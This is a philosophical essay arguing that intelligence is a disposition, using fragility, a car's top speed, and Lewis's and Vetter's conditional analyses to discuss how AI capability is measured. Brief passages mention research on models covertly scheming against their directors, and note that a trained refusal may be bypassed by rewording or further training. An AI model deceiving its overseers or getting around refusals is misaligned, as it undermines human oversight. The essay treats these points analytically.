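# Intelligence as a Disposition: Judging Machines by What They Would Do

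## What a disposition is, and what the top speed of a car illustrates

According to the dispositional view, intelligence consists in how a person, an animal or a machine would perform in suitable circumstances, whether or not those circumstances ever arise. This makes intelligence similar to solubility or fragility. A sugar lump in a closed tin is soluble even though it isn't dissolving, and a glass at the back of a cupboard is fragile even though it is in one piece. If intelligence is like this, a chess program that nobody is running can still be a strong player, and its past results are evidence of its strength rather than the strength itself. This matters to people who build, buy or regulate artificial intelligence (AI), because they want to know what a system could do but can observe only what it has done. Critics of the view doubt that facts about what a system would do are enough to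 make it intelligent.

Philosophers worked out the vocabulary for all this on things much simpler than minds.

### The fragile glass

A *disposition* is a property that consists in, or is marked by, how a thing would behave in certain circumstances. *The Metaphysics of Dispositions* (McKitrick, 1999) explains the related terms using the fragility of a glass. The *manifestation* of fragility is the behaviour that displays it, which is shattering. The *circumstances of manifestation* include a trigger, such as a blow, and background conditions, such as the surrounding temperature and gravity, without which the blow would have little effect. The *causal basis* is the feature of the glass that causes it to shatter when struck. Strain breaks a few of the silicon bonds, those breaks cause others, and the glass shatters.

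The same disposition can have different causal bases. As McKitrick points out, an eggshell and a crystal wine glass are both fragile, though their structures have little in common. A single basis can also underlie more than one disposition, as it does in metals, which conduct both electricity and heat. Philosophers still disagree about whether the fragility of a particular glass is identical to its molecular structure. David Armstrong held that it is, and Paterson (2018), in *Doxastic Dispositions*, argues that it is not. The car example below does not depend on the answer.

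Dispositions are distinctive because an object can have one without ever manifesting it. A match can be flammable for its whole existence and never burn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) states that, in general, nothing in an object's actual behaviour is necessary for it to have the dispositions it has. Nelson Goodman, whose work in the 1940s and 1950s set much of the modern agenda, found this a little eerie and wrote that things are full of "threats and promises". Rooij and Schulz (2021), in *Natural Kinds and Dispositions*, contrast "this piece burns now", which reports an episode, with "this liquid is flammable", which ascribes a lasting property that simple observation cannot easily confirm or refute. Most philosophers also recognise *categorical* properties, such as being square, which have no characteristic manifestation. Some properties, such as negative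 charge, are hard to classify as either dispositional or categorical.

### Judging what would happen

Calling a glass fragile means, roughly, accepting the *counterfactual* that it would shatter if it hit a stone floor. A counterfactual states what would happen if something were the case. Despite the name, the "if" part may be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example of a doctor who infers that if Jones had taken arsenic, he would have shown exactly the symptoms he is showing now. That could be a reason to think Jones did take arsenic.

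The standard account of how an "if" statement about something that never happened can be true comes from Stalnaker (1968) and a related theory by David Lewis (1973). Such a statement is true if, when we change the actual situation as little as possible to make the "if" part true, the "then" part is true as well. The formal version uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. As Kment summarizes it in *Counterfactuals and Explanation*, "if *p* had been the case, *q* would have been" is true in a world *w* exactly when *q* is true in all the worlds closest to *w* where *p* is true.

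A dry match that nobody ever strikes would have lit if someone had struck it. The closest circumstances in which someone strikes it still contain oxygen, a dry match head and a rough enough surface, because nothing about the striking gives us a reason to remove them. But we cannot hold every actual fact fixed, because one of them is that the match is unlit, and keeping that fact would make the counterfactual false. Goodman saw that it is very hard to say which facts to keep without already relying on other counterfactuals. He also saw that adding to the "if" part can reverse the verdict. For example, if someone had struck the match in a room without oxygen, it would not have lit.

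The theory of closest worlds organises these judgements, but somebody still has to decide which similarities between worlds count and for how much, the question Kment's paper is about. Context partly determines which similarities count. In W. V. Quine's old example, the question is what Caesar would have done if he had been in command in the Korean War. In a conversation about Caesar's ruthlessness, the answer is that he would have used the atom bomb, while in one about the weapons he knew, it is that he would have used catapults.

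The link between a disposition and its counterfactual is also inexact. A fragile glass would survive a blow from a feather, and David Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* shows that a thing can lose its disposition at the moment it is tested. For ordinary purposes, the counterfactual still makes it useful to call a glass fragile, since it lets us infer how to pack the glass.

### The parked car

A car's top speed is a disposition expressed as a number. It is the highest speed the car would approach if a driver held the throttle fully open for as long as necessary on a flat, straight road in still air, with the engine in good order. A car parked in a garage has a top speed in this sense, and its top speed is the same even if nobody ever drives it that fast.

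Most fast cars are in a similar position. The motoring magazine of the insurer Adrian Flux calls the share of very fast cars that anyone has driven at very high speed "incalculably small". The law is one obstacle, but the main one, according to the magazine, is distance. A car that reaches 60 miles an hour in about three and a half seconds might need a minute to get from 190 to 200, and would cover more than five kilometres of clear road in that time.

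The garage also shows why the "if" part needs to specify the conditions. If someone opened the throttle of this car now, it would hit the garage wall. So the bare counterfactual "if someone opened the throttle, it would reach 229 km/h" is false, even though the car still has a top speed of 229 km/h. The top speed corresponds to a longer counterfactual that mentions the road, the air and the engine.

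We can work the figure out without moving the car. Air resistance pushes back with a force equal to half the air density times the drag area times the square of the speed, where the drag area is the car's frontal area multiplied by a coefficient for its shape. Power is force times speed. If we ignore the rolling resistance of the tyres, the car stops gaining speed when the air absorbs all the power that reaches the wheels:

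$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,A\,v^{3}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v = \left(\frac{2P}{\rho A}\right)^{1/3}$$

Here $P$ is the power at the wheels, $\rho$ the density of the air, $A$ the drag area and $v$ the top speed. With 100 kilowatts at the wheels, a density of 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre and a drag area of 0.65 square metres, $v$ is the cube root of 200,000/0.78, or about 63.5 metres per second (229 km/h). Including 150 newtons of rolling resistance from the tyres lowers this to about 221 km/h.

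None of the inputs is a speed that the car has reached. An engineer can measure the power on a test bench and the drag area in a wind tunnel without ever driving the car. This answers, for cars, a puzzle that Stalnaker raises about counterfactuals in general. They seem to be factual claims about unrealised possibilities, yet we can gather evidence only in the actual world. The evidence for how fast a car would go comes from its engine and bodywork, together with physical laws that we have tested on other occasions.

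The formula also explains why the car takes a minute to get from 190 to 200. At 60 metres per second, our 100-kilowatt car uses about 84 kilowatts to overcome air resistance, and at 63 it has only about 2.5 kilowatts left for accelerating. The same top speed can have different causal bases, just as fragility can. A car with 80 kilowatts and a drag area of 0.52 square metres has the same ratio of power to drag area, and so the same top speed of 229 km/h.

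Changing the stipulated conditions changes the answer, even though the car stays the same. Into a steady headwind of 10 metres per second, our car would reach only about 57 metres per second over the ground, or 205 km/h. This answer is compatible with the first because we have asked a different question.

### Ability and performance in machines

A machine that solves problems fits the same pattern. Its *ability*, or capability, is what it can do, whether or not it is doing it at the time. Its *performance* is what it did on a given occasion. The table compares the three cases, with a neural network as the machine.

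| | Glass | Car | Problem-solving machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition | Fragility | A top speed of 229 km/h | Ability to solve problems of some kind |
| Manifestation | Shattering | Travelling at 229 km/h | Producing a correct solution |
| Trigger | A blow | A driver opens the throttle | Someone sets a problem and asks for a solution |
| Background conditions | Normal temperature, no padding | Flat road, still air, sound engine | Working hardware, enough time, the necessary tools |
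| Causal basis | Molecular bonds | Engine power and drag area | The network's structure and its weights, the numbers that training has fixed |

*Extended Intelligence* (Barack and Jaegle, 2022) defines intelligence as the disposition to perform tasks successfully. An intelligent agent succeeds at a task when it is motivated to do it and conditions allow it, much as a car reaches its top speed when the throttle is open and the road is suitable. The paper also explains why intelligence involves more than past performance. When we call a student good at mathematics, we mean not only that she has solved some problems but that she could solve others she has not yet seen.

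Ability in this sense comes in degrees, but some things lack it entirely. A slow car has a low top speed. Barack and Jaegle's example of something with no ability is a rock on a tennis court. The rock does not play tennis at all, however many balls are served to it, so it would be wrong to say that it plays extremely badly.

Some dispositions are not abilities, such as the fragility of the vase in *Are Abilities Dispositions?*, which stays fragile even in bubble wrap. *Capabilities* (2024), which proposes a way to classify such properties, defines a capability as a disposition that someone has a stake in. This seems right for machines, at least to the extent that "solving" a problem presupposes a *success condition*, a rule people choose for deciding whether an output counts as doing the task.

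Good performance is stronger evidence of ability than poor performance is of its absence. A car that does 200 km/h on a level road in still air has a top speed of at least 200, but if we see it doing 50 in town, we learn almost nothing about how much faster it could go. Likewise, a machine's failures are often poor evidence of the limits of its ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) gives a case from cybersecurity, where early evaluations had brought out much less than a model could do. A project called Naptime then put the same model in a new *harness*, the software that supplies a model's inputs, memory and tools and carries out its outputs. In this harness, the model exploited 71 per cent of the software vulnerabilities at the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts.

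People who read test scores easily confuse performance with capability. When someone with a serious brain injury gets a low IQ score, we naturally take it to show what the person can do as well as what they did, but Genetics and Human Agency's *Does IQ measure cognitive capacity?* finds no easy rule for when that reading is correct. In AI, *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines capability as what a system can do "under a stated evaluation protocol", which is like specifying the road when stating a car's top speed. The paper slightly overstates the case when it adds that capability is clearly observable through benchmarks, because a benchmark run records performance, from which we infer capability.

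A machine's tendencies are also dispositions, but they differ from its abilities. A sports car that can reach 229 km/h has no tendency to do so on the school run. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on whether AI models "scheme" by covertly working against the people who direct them, argues that capability and propensity must be tested separately, because nobody knows how the two are related or whether both grow as models get larger. The two have different "if" parts. The ability to deceive is what the model would do if it were fully directed at deceiving, while the propensity is what it would do in its ordinary work without that direction.

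### Where the car is a poor guide

Top speed is a single number for one kind of manifestation, whereas intelligence has many kinds. *The Material Mind*, a philosophical study of mental properties and their physical basis, spells out "Mary is intelligent" as a series of conditionals: given a complex mathematical problem, she would solve it easily, and faced with a difficult choice, she would weigh the alternatives sensibly. Someone who does one of these well may not do the other well. Even fragility is less clearly defined than top speed, since it is unclear whether splintering, or the collapse of a house of cards, counts as its manifestation. It is therefore an open question whether a single number could rank systems across so many manifestations of intelligence, as top speed ranks cars.

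People also agree on the standard conditions for measuring top speed. Carmakers don't quote the speed a car would reach going downhill, for example. There is no such agreement about how much time, how many attempts or which tools a machine should get, and the Naptime case shows how much the choice can matter.

A driver can feel when the throttle is fully open because it has a stop. But *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* reports no principled way to tell whether a test has drawn out an AI model's best performance. The search for prompts, tools or training that bring out that performance is called *elicitation*, and a tester who stops searching does not know how much better the model could have done.

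The most serious difference is that a formula links top speed to its causal basis. The formula gives a ceiling as well as a prediction, so no driver, however skilled, will hold our car above 229 km/h on level ground in still air. Engineers have complete access to a network's weights, but no known formula lets them work out from those weights the hardest problem the network could solve. They have to run the network, which can show that an ability reaches at least a certain level, but the runs alone do not show its upper limit.

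## The claim that intelligence is a disposition, and the trouble with stating it as a conditional

Intelligence shows itself in a great many ways, unlike top speed, which shows itself in only one. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle based his account of intelligence on a difference of this kind. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he classes both habits and intelligent capacities as dispositions, but argues that they are of different sorts.

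### Skill and habit

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1945) argues against the idea that intelligence is a special inner faculty. On that view, a practical action is intelligent only because an inner act of considering some proposition accompanies it, so a clown's tumbling is witty because of a second, hidden performance in his head. Ryle objects that the hidden performance explains nothing until someone says what makes *it* intelligent.

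Ryle's own account also looks beyond the single performance, to what else the person can and would do. A soldier's bull's-eye was skill if he could get on or near it again when the wind strengthened or the target moved, and luck if he couldn't. When a drunkard at a chessboard makes the one move that wrecks his opponent's plan, the spectators put it down to luck if most of his other moves break the rules, if he probably wouldn't repeat the move in the same position, and if he couldn't explain why he made it or even describe the threat to his own king. A master might have made the same move, but for Ryle the two players differ in which "could" and "would" statements are true of them.

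A habit is also a matter of what someone would do, but its manifestations are nearly all alike. Ryle's example is smoking, which he calls a *single-track* disposition. Hardness is more varied, since a hard object resists deformation, makes a sharp sound when struck, and causes other things to bounce off it. Stating everything we imply by calling an animal gregarious would take an endless series of conditionals. Intelligence is also a disposition of this kind, with exercises that are "indefinitely heterogeneous". Jane Austen had to put the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice* in many situations to show her particular pride, because it did not consist in any one type of reaction.

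Ryle adds that people repeat a habit unchanged but adjust a skill as they use it. Drill produces a habit by repetition, until a recruit can slope arms in his sleep. A skilled mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark tests his footholds, tends not to repeat a mistake, and keeps using a trick that works. People who can cope with new situations can usually learn from them too, but a machine may have one ability without the other. A chess program may find good moves in positions that nobody has ever reached and carry nothing over from one game to the next. Ryle's emphasis on coping with the unprecedented supports calling such a program intelligent, but his remark that the intelligent agent "is still learning" counts against it.

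### The argument from new problems

Barack and Jaegle rely on novelty alone. Their argument that intelligence is a disposition has three premises.

The first is that intelligence implies success on problems the agent has not yet met, as with the student who is good at mathematics. So an agent must be able to have intelligence without exercising it.

The second premise is that intelligence is not a mechanism, which Barack and Jaegle define as a set of parts and activities whose causal organisation produces some phenomenon. A mechanism can exist while idle, so it satisfies the first premise. But a different causal organisation makes a different mechanism, so if intelligence were a mechanism, systems organised differently would have different intelligences. This seems wrong, because two people with quite different brains need not differ in intelligence, and an animal may match a human at a particular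 task. A defender of mechanisms might reply that intelligence is whatever fits an abstract outline that omits most of the details in which brains differ. Barack and Jaegle answer that an outline is not a mechanism, and that once it omits enough detail it may be no different from a disposition. They also think systems with different outlines could behave with similar intelligence, which would bring back the original problem.

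The third premise is that intelligence is not an all-or-nothing capacity. If the capacity to make pancakes requires making decent ones, a cook who can make only bad pancakes lacks it. Intelligence has no such high threshold, because it covers everything from barely managing a task to doing it as well as possible. Barack and Jaegle conclude that intelligence is a disposition, because a disposition can go unexercised, can rest on different structures, and comes in degrees.

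They offer this as motivation for their view rather than as a proof, which seems right. The third premise rules out only capacities with a high threshold, and they accept that their account would work equally well for a capacity with a low one. The second premise is more controversial, because anyone who thinks a machine's intelligence depends on how it arrives at its answers will reject it. The dispute over lookup tables, which store every answer in advance, is largely about this.

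Barack and Jaegle also apply four marks of a disposition, which they take from McKitrick:

1. A disposition has a characteristic manifestation. For intelligence, this is performing tasks successfully.
2. Particular circumstances trigger the manifestation. For intelligence, these are motivation and conditions that allow success.
3. A counterfactual is typically true of whatever has the disposition. If the agent were motivated and the conditions were suitable, it would succeed.
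4. We can refer to the disposition with an explicit phrase, as in "the disposition to perform tasks successfully".

Intelligence passes the test, but the test is fairly easy to pass. The third mark may not even separate dispositions from shapes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher Hugh Mellor's argument that if someone correctly counted the corners of a triangle, the result would be three, although being triangular is a standard example of a property that is not a disposition. The second mark risks being empty, because almost anything satisfies it if "conditions that allow success" just means whatever conditions would lead to success. To say something definite about a machine, we have to specify the time, tools and instructions without mentioning the outcome.

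### Conduct as the rival

On a rival view, being intelligent consists in actually acting intelligently, and claims about problems that someone never attempts are at most predictions. Coelho Mollo (2022), in *Intelligent Behaviour*, proposes a behavioural, operational characterisation of intelligence for the various sciences that use the notion. This need not amount to the rival view, because a behavioural characterisation can include possible as well as actual behaviour. Ryle himself comes close to the rival view in places. He holds that a boxer's cleverness depends on how he fights, and that someone who plans brilliantly but fights badly is an inferior fighter.

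The drunkard's chess move is a problem for the rival view, since his conduct was the same as a good player's. A defender could reply that we should judge the whole record, not a single move. But suppose two programs each play one game of chess, and their owner then deletes both. One searches for strong moves, while the other picks legal moves at random and by coincidence picks the same ones. Their whole records are identical, but only the first was any good at chess. The difference seems to be that the first would have responded sensibly if its opponent had played differently.

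### The simple conditional and its counterexamples

If intelligence is a disposition, it is natural to spell it out as a conditional. *Against Extrinsic Dispositions* proposes that a single counterfactual can replace McKitrick's four marks. An object has a disposition if and only if, under a certain condition, it would interact with another object in a certain way. Ryle, Goodman and Quine all accepted something similar, which philosophers call the *simple conditional analysis*:

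$$x \text{ is disposed to give response } r \text{ to trigger } s \iff (s \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} r)$$

$A \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} B$ means "if A were to happen, B would happen". On this analysis, something has a disposition if and only if it would respond to the trigger. There are counterexamples in both directions.

The philosopher C. B. Martin devised an example called the *electro-fink*. A wire is live if it is disposed to carry current when a conductor touches it. Suppose a dead wire is connected to a device, the electro-fink, that detects an approaching conductor and makes the wire live just in time. The wire is dead now, even though it would carry current if a conductor touched it. The device can also run in reverse, making a live wire dead whenever a conductor approaches. In that case the wire is live now but would not carry current if touched. A *fink* is something that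 creates or removes a disposition at the moment of testing.

*Finkish Dispositions* points out that an ordinary circuit breaker can serve as the reverse version, provided the disposition takes some time to manifest. One such disposition is delivering enough power for long enough to electrocute someone. The current starts to flow, and the breaker interrupts it before it can kill.

A machine could have a fink too. Suppose a monitoring program overwrites part of a model's weights whenever someone asks about explosives, before the model can answer. Until someone asks, the model has the ability to answer, but the conditional "if someone asked, it would answer" is false. The opposite kind of fink would train a model on Welsh after a question in Welsh arrives but before the model replies. The model would answer well, although it had not learned Welsh when the question arrived.

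A *mask* leaves the disposition in place and blocks its manifestation. If we wrap a glass in packing material and drop it, the glass survives, but the packing does not change its molecular structure. A *content filter* on an AI model can work this way. It is a separate program that reads the model's output and withholds anything on a forbidden subject. The model produces the same answer whether the filter is on or off, but with the filter on, the user never sees it.

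Developers can also train a model to refuse. The same weights then store the chemistry and produce the refusal, so nothing outside the model blocks the answer. Philosophers disagree about whether something can mask its own disposition. In a case from Sungho Choi, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an object has the microstructure of a fragile glass and another internal property that would destroy this microstructure if anything struck the object. Choi denies that the object is fragile, and several other philosophers have criticised this view. Lewis, by contrast, accepts that a glass could be disposed to break when struck and also disposed not to break, because of two different internal properties. The comparison with refusal is inexact, since these objects would lose their fragile structure, while the refusing model keeps its weights.

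The disagreement is easier to handle if we state the response and the trigger in full. A model that has learned to refuse chemistry questions is not disposed to answer them when asked plainly, but it may still be able to work out the answers. If it answers when the user rewords the question, or after a little further training that contains no chemistry, then it already had that ability.

A *mimic* produces the outward result without the disposition. The standard example is the Hater of Styrofoam, who tears a styrofoam dish apart whenever he hears something strike it. When he is in earshot, the dish would end up broken if struck, though it isn't fragile in the usual sense. Similarly, if a mathematics test and its answers were in a model's training data, the model may answer question 17 correctly from memory without being able to solve problems of that kind. Ryle gives a human example, in which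 one boy answers a multiplication problem correctly by rote while thinking about cricket, and another gives the same answer by working it out.

Some cases are on the borderline between a masked ability and a lost one. The car with a top speed of 229 km/h could be limited to 120 in three ways. One speed governor applies the brakes at 120 and leaves the engine as powerful as before, so it is a mask. Another cuts the fuel supply at 120, which makes it more like a circuit breaker, because the engine stops delivering the power that a higher speed requires. A mechanic could also fit an engine that delivers only about 14 kilowatts to the wheels, which is what the car needs to overcome air resistance at 120. With that engine, nobody would say that the car could still do 229, although it stops gaining speed at 120 in all three cases.

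Chess programs with a beginner's level also raise the question of whether an ability that isn't shown is still there. The setting may stop the search after two moves, or a programmer may have deleted the code that looks any further. Roughly, the ability is still there if removing an obstacle would restore the stronger play, but not if someone would have to put back the part that produced it. A model's trained refusal is hard to classify with this test because removing the refusal may take more training. The answer then depends on whether the extra training supplies missing knowledge or only stops the model from refusing.

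### Holding the causal basis fixed

To deal with finks, Lewis asks what would happen if the object kept its causal basis throughout the test. On his reformed analysis, something is disposed at a given time to give response *r* to trigger *s* if and only if it has at that time some property B that meets three conditions:

- B is intrinsic, which means that having it does not depend on the surroundings.
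- If the trigger occurred and the object kept B for long enough, the response would follow.
- The trigger and B would together cause the response, and B would be the whole of the object's own contribution to the cause.

A live wire with a reverse-cycle fink now counts as live. If a conductor touched the wire and the wire kept the property that makes it conduct, current would flow. But the wire would lose that property if a conductor touched it. Lewis points out that these two counterfactuals are consistent. The first concerns a more remote possibility, but we can still ask what would happen in it.

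Without the third condition, the analysis would count irrelevant properties as B. Suppose a tough glass would become fragile the moment something struck it. If it were struck and kept its colour, it would break, so its colour would qualify as B. Requiring B to be the object's whole contribution also excludes the case where the glass has half of what it needs to be fragile and would gain the other half on impact.

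We cannot hold the object's entire internal state fixed, because a glass that stayed exactly the same inside could not bend or vibrate, and so could not break. A computer whose internal state never changed could not compute anything either. For a neural network, the natural choice of B is the weights, because they can stay the same while the numbers passing through the network change with every input.

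With this choice, Lewis's analysis gives the right result for both machine finks. The model whose monitor would overwrite its weights can answer questions about explosives, because it would answer them if it kept its current weights. The model that would receive its Welsh training at the last moment does not yet know Welsh, because it would not reply well with its current weights.

The analysis does less well with masks. Schlosser also notes this in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, before proposing a reformulation. A glass in packing material keeps its structure when struck but does not break. Lewis would describe the trigger more carefully. A poison, for example, is something that kills people who ingest it *without the antidote*. He suspects that the choice between this description and talk of masks is only a matter of book-keeping. His approach seems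 fine for a content filter, since we can say that the model is disposed to answer when asked with the filter off.

But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a tension in Lewis's position. One of his main arguments against the simple analysis is that exact duplicates must have the same dispositions. If a packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, while its unpacked duplicate is, then duplicates can have different dispositions.

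In discussing mimics, Lewis suggests that fragile things must break by a certain direct and standard process, which does not include someone tearing them apart. Other dispositions require only a result. HIV is a lethal virus even though it works by weakening the body's defences so that other infections kill the patient. It is not obvious whether intelligence requires a certain process or only a result. Barack and Jaegle's second premise suggests that only the result matters, because different mechanisms can be equally intelligent. Memorised answers suggest that the process matters too. Lewis's analysis does not exclude memorised answers, since the model's own weights cause the correct output.

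We can often tell whether a model has memorised the answers or can solve the problems, even if we know nothing about how it produces its answers. If we change the numbers in question 17, the model that memorised the answers gets it wrong. The difference shows up only when we consider more than one trigger.

### Counting the cases

Choi and Lars Gundersen have defended the simple analysis by making the trigger more specific, much as Lewis does with poison. They say that a packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, but is disposed to break when struck without packing. Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, argue that no single conditional is adequate, however specific.

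In *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, Vetter sets out their main examples. A sturdy concrete block has one weak spot and would break if it fell onto a particular corner at exactly the right angle and with the right force. If we specify the trigger down to the height of the fall, the hardness of the floor and the density of the air, we may happen to describe this very fall. The block would then satisfy the conditional without being fragile. Conversely, a crystal glass might survive one exact kind of fall but break in all the others. And since a conditional is either true or false, it cannot explain how one glass can be more fragile than another.

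They propose that an object has a disposition if and only if it would respond in a suitable proportion of the cases in which the trigger occurs. The suitable proportion depends on the context. A concrete block with one weak spot would break in very few falls, while the crystal glass would break in nearly all of them. One glass is more fragile than another if it would break in more cases.

The same approach gives degrees of ability. Suppose we set 1,000 different multiplication problems, and one machine would solve 940 of them and another 610. A third machine has memorised the answers to 12 and would fail on the rest. The first is better at multiplication than the second, and we have no reason to say that the third can multiply at all, even though 12 conditionals about particular problems are true of it. But the test has to include problems the machine hasn't memorised, because the third machine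 would get a perfect score on a test of just those 12.

The proposal also deals with masks that come from outside. A packed glass is still fragile because it would break in most of the cases in which something strikes it, including those where it has no packing. Likewise, the cases in which someone asks a model a question include many where no filter is running. Trained refusal, however, is present in all the cases, because they vary the model's surroundings and keep the model the same. If the model answers only when the user finds an odd wording, it has a weak disposition to answer. We learn little from this about how well it would do if it tried, which is a different conditional.

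Vetter raises a problem about chance. An object that has a 99 per cent chance of breaking however we drop it is certainly fragile. But it has some chance of surviving every kind of fall, so arguably we cannot say of any kind of fall that the object *would* break. Hájek, in *Minkish dispositions*, raises a similar problem for the simple analysis, using everyday dispositions that an object has even though it might not respond to the trigger.

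In physics, this problem depends on disputed interpretations of quantum mechanics, but it is common with AI models. Many language models choose their words by sampling from a probability distribution, so the same model can answer the same question correctly one time and incorrectly the next. Manley and Wasserman suggest replacing "would" with "would probably", but admit that this doesn't capture degrees properly. Vetter prefers to specify each case completely, including how the chance events turn out, and then count the cases in which the object responds.

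The table compares the three ways of counting for imaginary machines, where "probably" means more than half the time and all problems count equally.

| Machine | Problems it would solve every time | Problems it would probably solve | Fully specific cases in which it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 99% chance on every problem | 0% | 100% | 99% |
| B: 60% chance on every problem | 0% | 100% | 60% |
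| C: always solves 60% of problems, never the others | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Vetter's way of counting is the only one that ranks A above B and gives both sensible scores. She also argues that it is simpler than "would probably", which needs one threshold for the chance of success on a problem and another for the share of problems. But her figure is the same for B and C, which are very different machines. If we ran B 101 times on each problem and took the majority answer, it would be right about 98 per cent of the time, assuming the runs are independent, while C would stay at 60 per cent. This is a reason to keep the two thresholds, and to record how the successes are distributed over problems as well as how many there are.

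A proportion of all possible cases is also hard to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there are infinitely many cases and we have no obvious way of comparing the sizes of infinite sets of them. Even finite sets can give strange results. Suppose a machine adds numbers of up to 20 digits perfectly and fails whenever either number is longer. Among all pairs of numbers with up to 21 digits, it adds only 1 per cent correctly. If we allow up to 30 digits, the share is one in a hundred billion billion. The machine is good at ordinary addition, and these figures are tiny only because most of the numbers up to any large limit are very long. To get a useful proportion, we have to give some problems more weight than others, and we can't learn which ones from the machine itself.

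### Keeping half of the conditional

Barack and Jaegle respond to the counterexamples by giving up half of the simple analysis. They keep the claim that if a system has a disposition, the corresponding conditional is true of it, but drop the claim that a true conditional is enough for having the disposition. Mimics and the dead wire that would become live just in time are then no longer counterexamples, because the conditional is true and the disposition is absent. The live wire that would go dead and the glass in packing material are still difficult, because they have the disposition although the conditional seems false.

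Barack and Jaegle's answer depends on a distinction between two ways of reading a conditional. Take the claim that if water fell from the sky, the falling stuff would contain hydrogen. On the *counterfactual* reading, "water" refers to H₂O, as it actually does, and we ask what H₂O would be like if it fell. On the *counteractual* reading, we imagine that the world is different to begin with, so "water" may refer to another liquid, which might not contain hydrogen. They argue that finks make the conditional false only on the counteractual reading. Actual glass does not harden when something strikes it, so glass that did would have to be a different material.

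This is reasonable for magical glass, but many finks and masks are real. A wire in a house with a circuit breaker is an actual wire, and the conditional can be false without any change in what "wire" refers to. The same is true of a glass in packing material. Barack and Jaegle can reply that adding a breaker changes the system, and that the conditional was about the wire without the breaker. But then they have to evaluate the conditional in surroundings other than the wire's actual ones, and they can't use the distinction between the two readings to choose those surroundings.

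They also argue that no system can be its own fink. If part of the system itself prevents the response, then the system would not respond to the trigger, and so it never had the disposition. On this view, a model that has learned to refuse either lacks the disposition to answer or is the wrong system to ascribe it to. This choice is connected to their thesis that the bearer of intelligence includes its context. But the last step of the argument relies on the link between dispositions and conditionals, so the argument does not independently support that link.

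Barack and Jaegle weaken the link further. They claim only that a disposition must have some trigger and response for which the conditional is true, not that these are always the same, just as someone who lives in a city must have some neighbour but no particular one. This claim is easier to defend but less useful to someone testing a machine. A model that has failed at a task under a thousand different wordings might still succeed under the next one, so the tester cannot conclude that it lacks the ability. Nor can the tester infer from a true conditional that the model has the ability, since Barack and Jaegle have given up that half of the analysis. Manley and Wasserman's proposal at least gives the tester a quantity to estimate, once somebody has decided which cases count.

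## Ability not in use and ability not yet acquired

A tester might count some cases in which somebody has trained the machine first. A model that fails every Welsh question today might answer most of them after a week of training. Whether those later successes show what the model can do now depends on whether we take its potential to mean ability it has but isn't using or ability it hasn't yet acquired.

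### Two kinds of potential knower

In *On the Soul* II.5, Aristotle says that a person can be a potential knower in two ways. One person has never studied grammar but could learn it because he is human. Another has learned grammar and isn't using it, but could whenever he wished if nothing external prevented him. Aristotle contrasts both with a third person, who is using his knowledge right now to recognise a particular letter A. The second person only has to start using what he knows, but the first needs to be taught, and the teaching will change him.

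Someone who knows grammar but isn't using it has an *unexercised ability*. For someone who could learn grammar through training but hasn't yet, it is an *acquirable ability*. The parked car's top speed of 229 km/h is like an unexercised ability, because the car already has it. If a mechanic tuned the engine to deliver 120 kilowatts instead of 100, the top speed would rise to about 243 km/h, since top speed grows with the cube root of power. Until the engine is tuned, the higher top speed is like an acquirable ability.

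The difference shows up in the conditionals. Let $S$ be someone setting a problem, $R$ the machine solving it, and $T$ a course of training:

$$\text{unexercised: } S \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} R \qquad\qquad \text{acquirable: } T \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} (S \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} R)$$

Finks and masks raise problems for both formulas, but the formulas show that an ability the machine could acquire involves one conditional inside another. If someone trained the machine, it would then be true that the machine would solve the problem if asked. Training changes the causal basis, while setting a problem leaves it unchanged.

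People use the word "potential" both for an ability not in use and for one not yet acquired. Hernández-Orallo (2017), in *Cognitive Development and Potential*, writes that "every ability is a potential", which fits a sleeping grammarian, who has an ability but is not using it. But a teacher who says a pupil has potential usually means the pupil could become good at something.

A language model that learns from its instructions may seem to fall between having an ability it isn't using and not yet having acquired one. Suppose it can translate a sentence of an invented language only when the user supplies a page of grammar and vocabulary. The page doesn't change the model's weights. It seems best to include the page in the description of the ability, and to say that the model could always translate with the page but still can't translate without it.

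### Potential as speed and probability

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2013) give the fullest treatment of acquirable ability in machines, in *On potential cognitive abilities in the machine kingdom*. They start by noting that we usually judge animals, including people, on what they could become. Many abilities appear only at a certain stage of development, and education can speed them up or spoil them. On their account, describing a potential ability usually means saying how likely the subject is to attain it and how quickly. They think the same should hold for machines, and that a machine's potential would be harder to measure than its present abilities but more informative.

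They give separate definitions for non-interactive and interactive machines. A non-interactive machine takes an input, computes and produces an output, as in the simplest version of a Turing machine, the idealised computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. An interactive machine exchanges signals with an environment, so its next input can depend on what it has just done. Most education is interactive in this sense, because a teacher who sees a mistake can set a different exercise.

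Their definitions also separate permanent potentials from temporal ones. *Potential Properties of Turing Machines* (Hernandez-Orallo and Dowe, 2012), a technical report on the same subject, calls the temporal ones "transitory". A machine can gain an ability and later lose it. Neural networks, for example, often get worse at an old task after training on a new one. A machine can even lose universality, the capacity to run any program that any computer could run. If a universal machine reads an input that sends it into an endless loop, it will never run another program. The computer scientist Chris Wallace proposed measuring the probability that a universal machine would stay universal forever while reading random input.

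A simple formula captures the part played by speed and probability. Suppose that the machine $M$ enters an environment $e$ drawn at random from a distribution $D$, and that we want to know whether it would have the ability $\varphi$ by time $t$:

$$\text{potential}(M, \varphi, t) = \Pr_{e \sim D}\big[\,M \text{ would have } \varphi \text{ by time } t \text{ in } e\,\big]$$

For a permanent version, we would add that the machine keeps the ability from then on.

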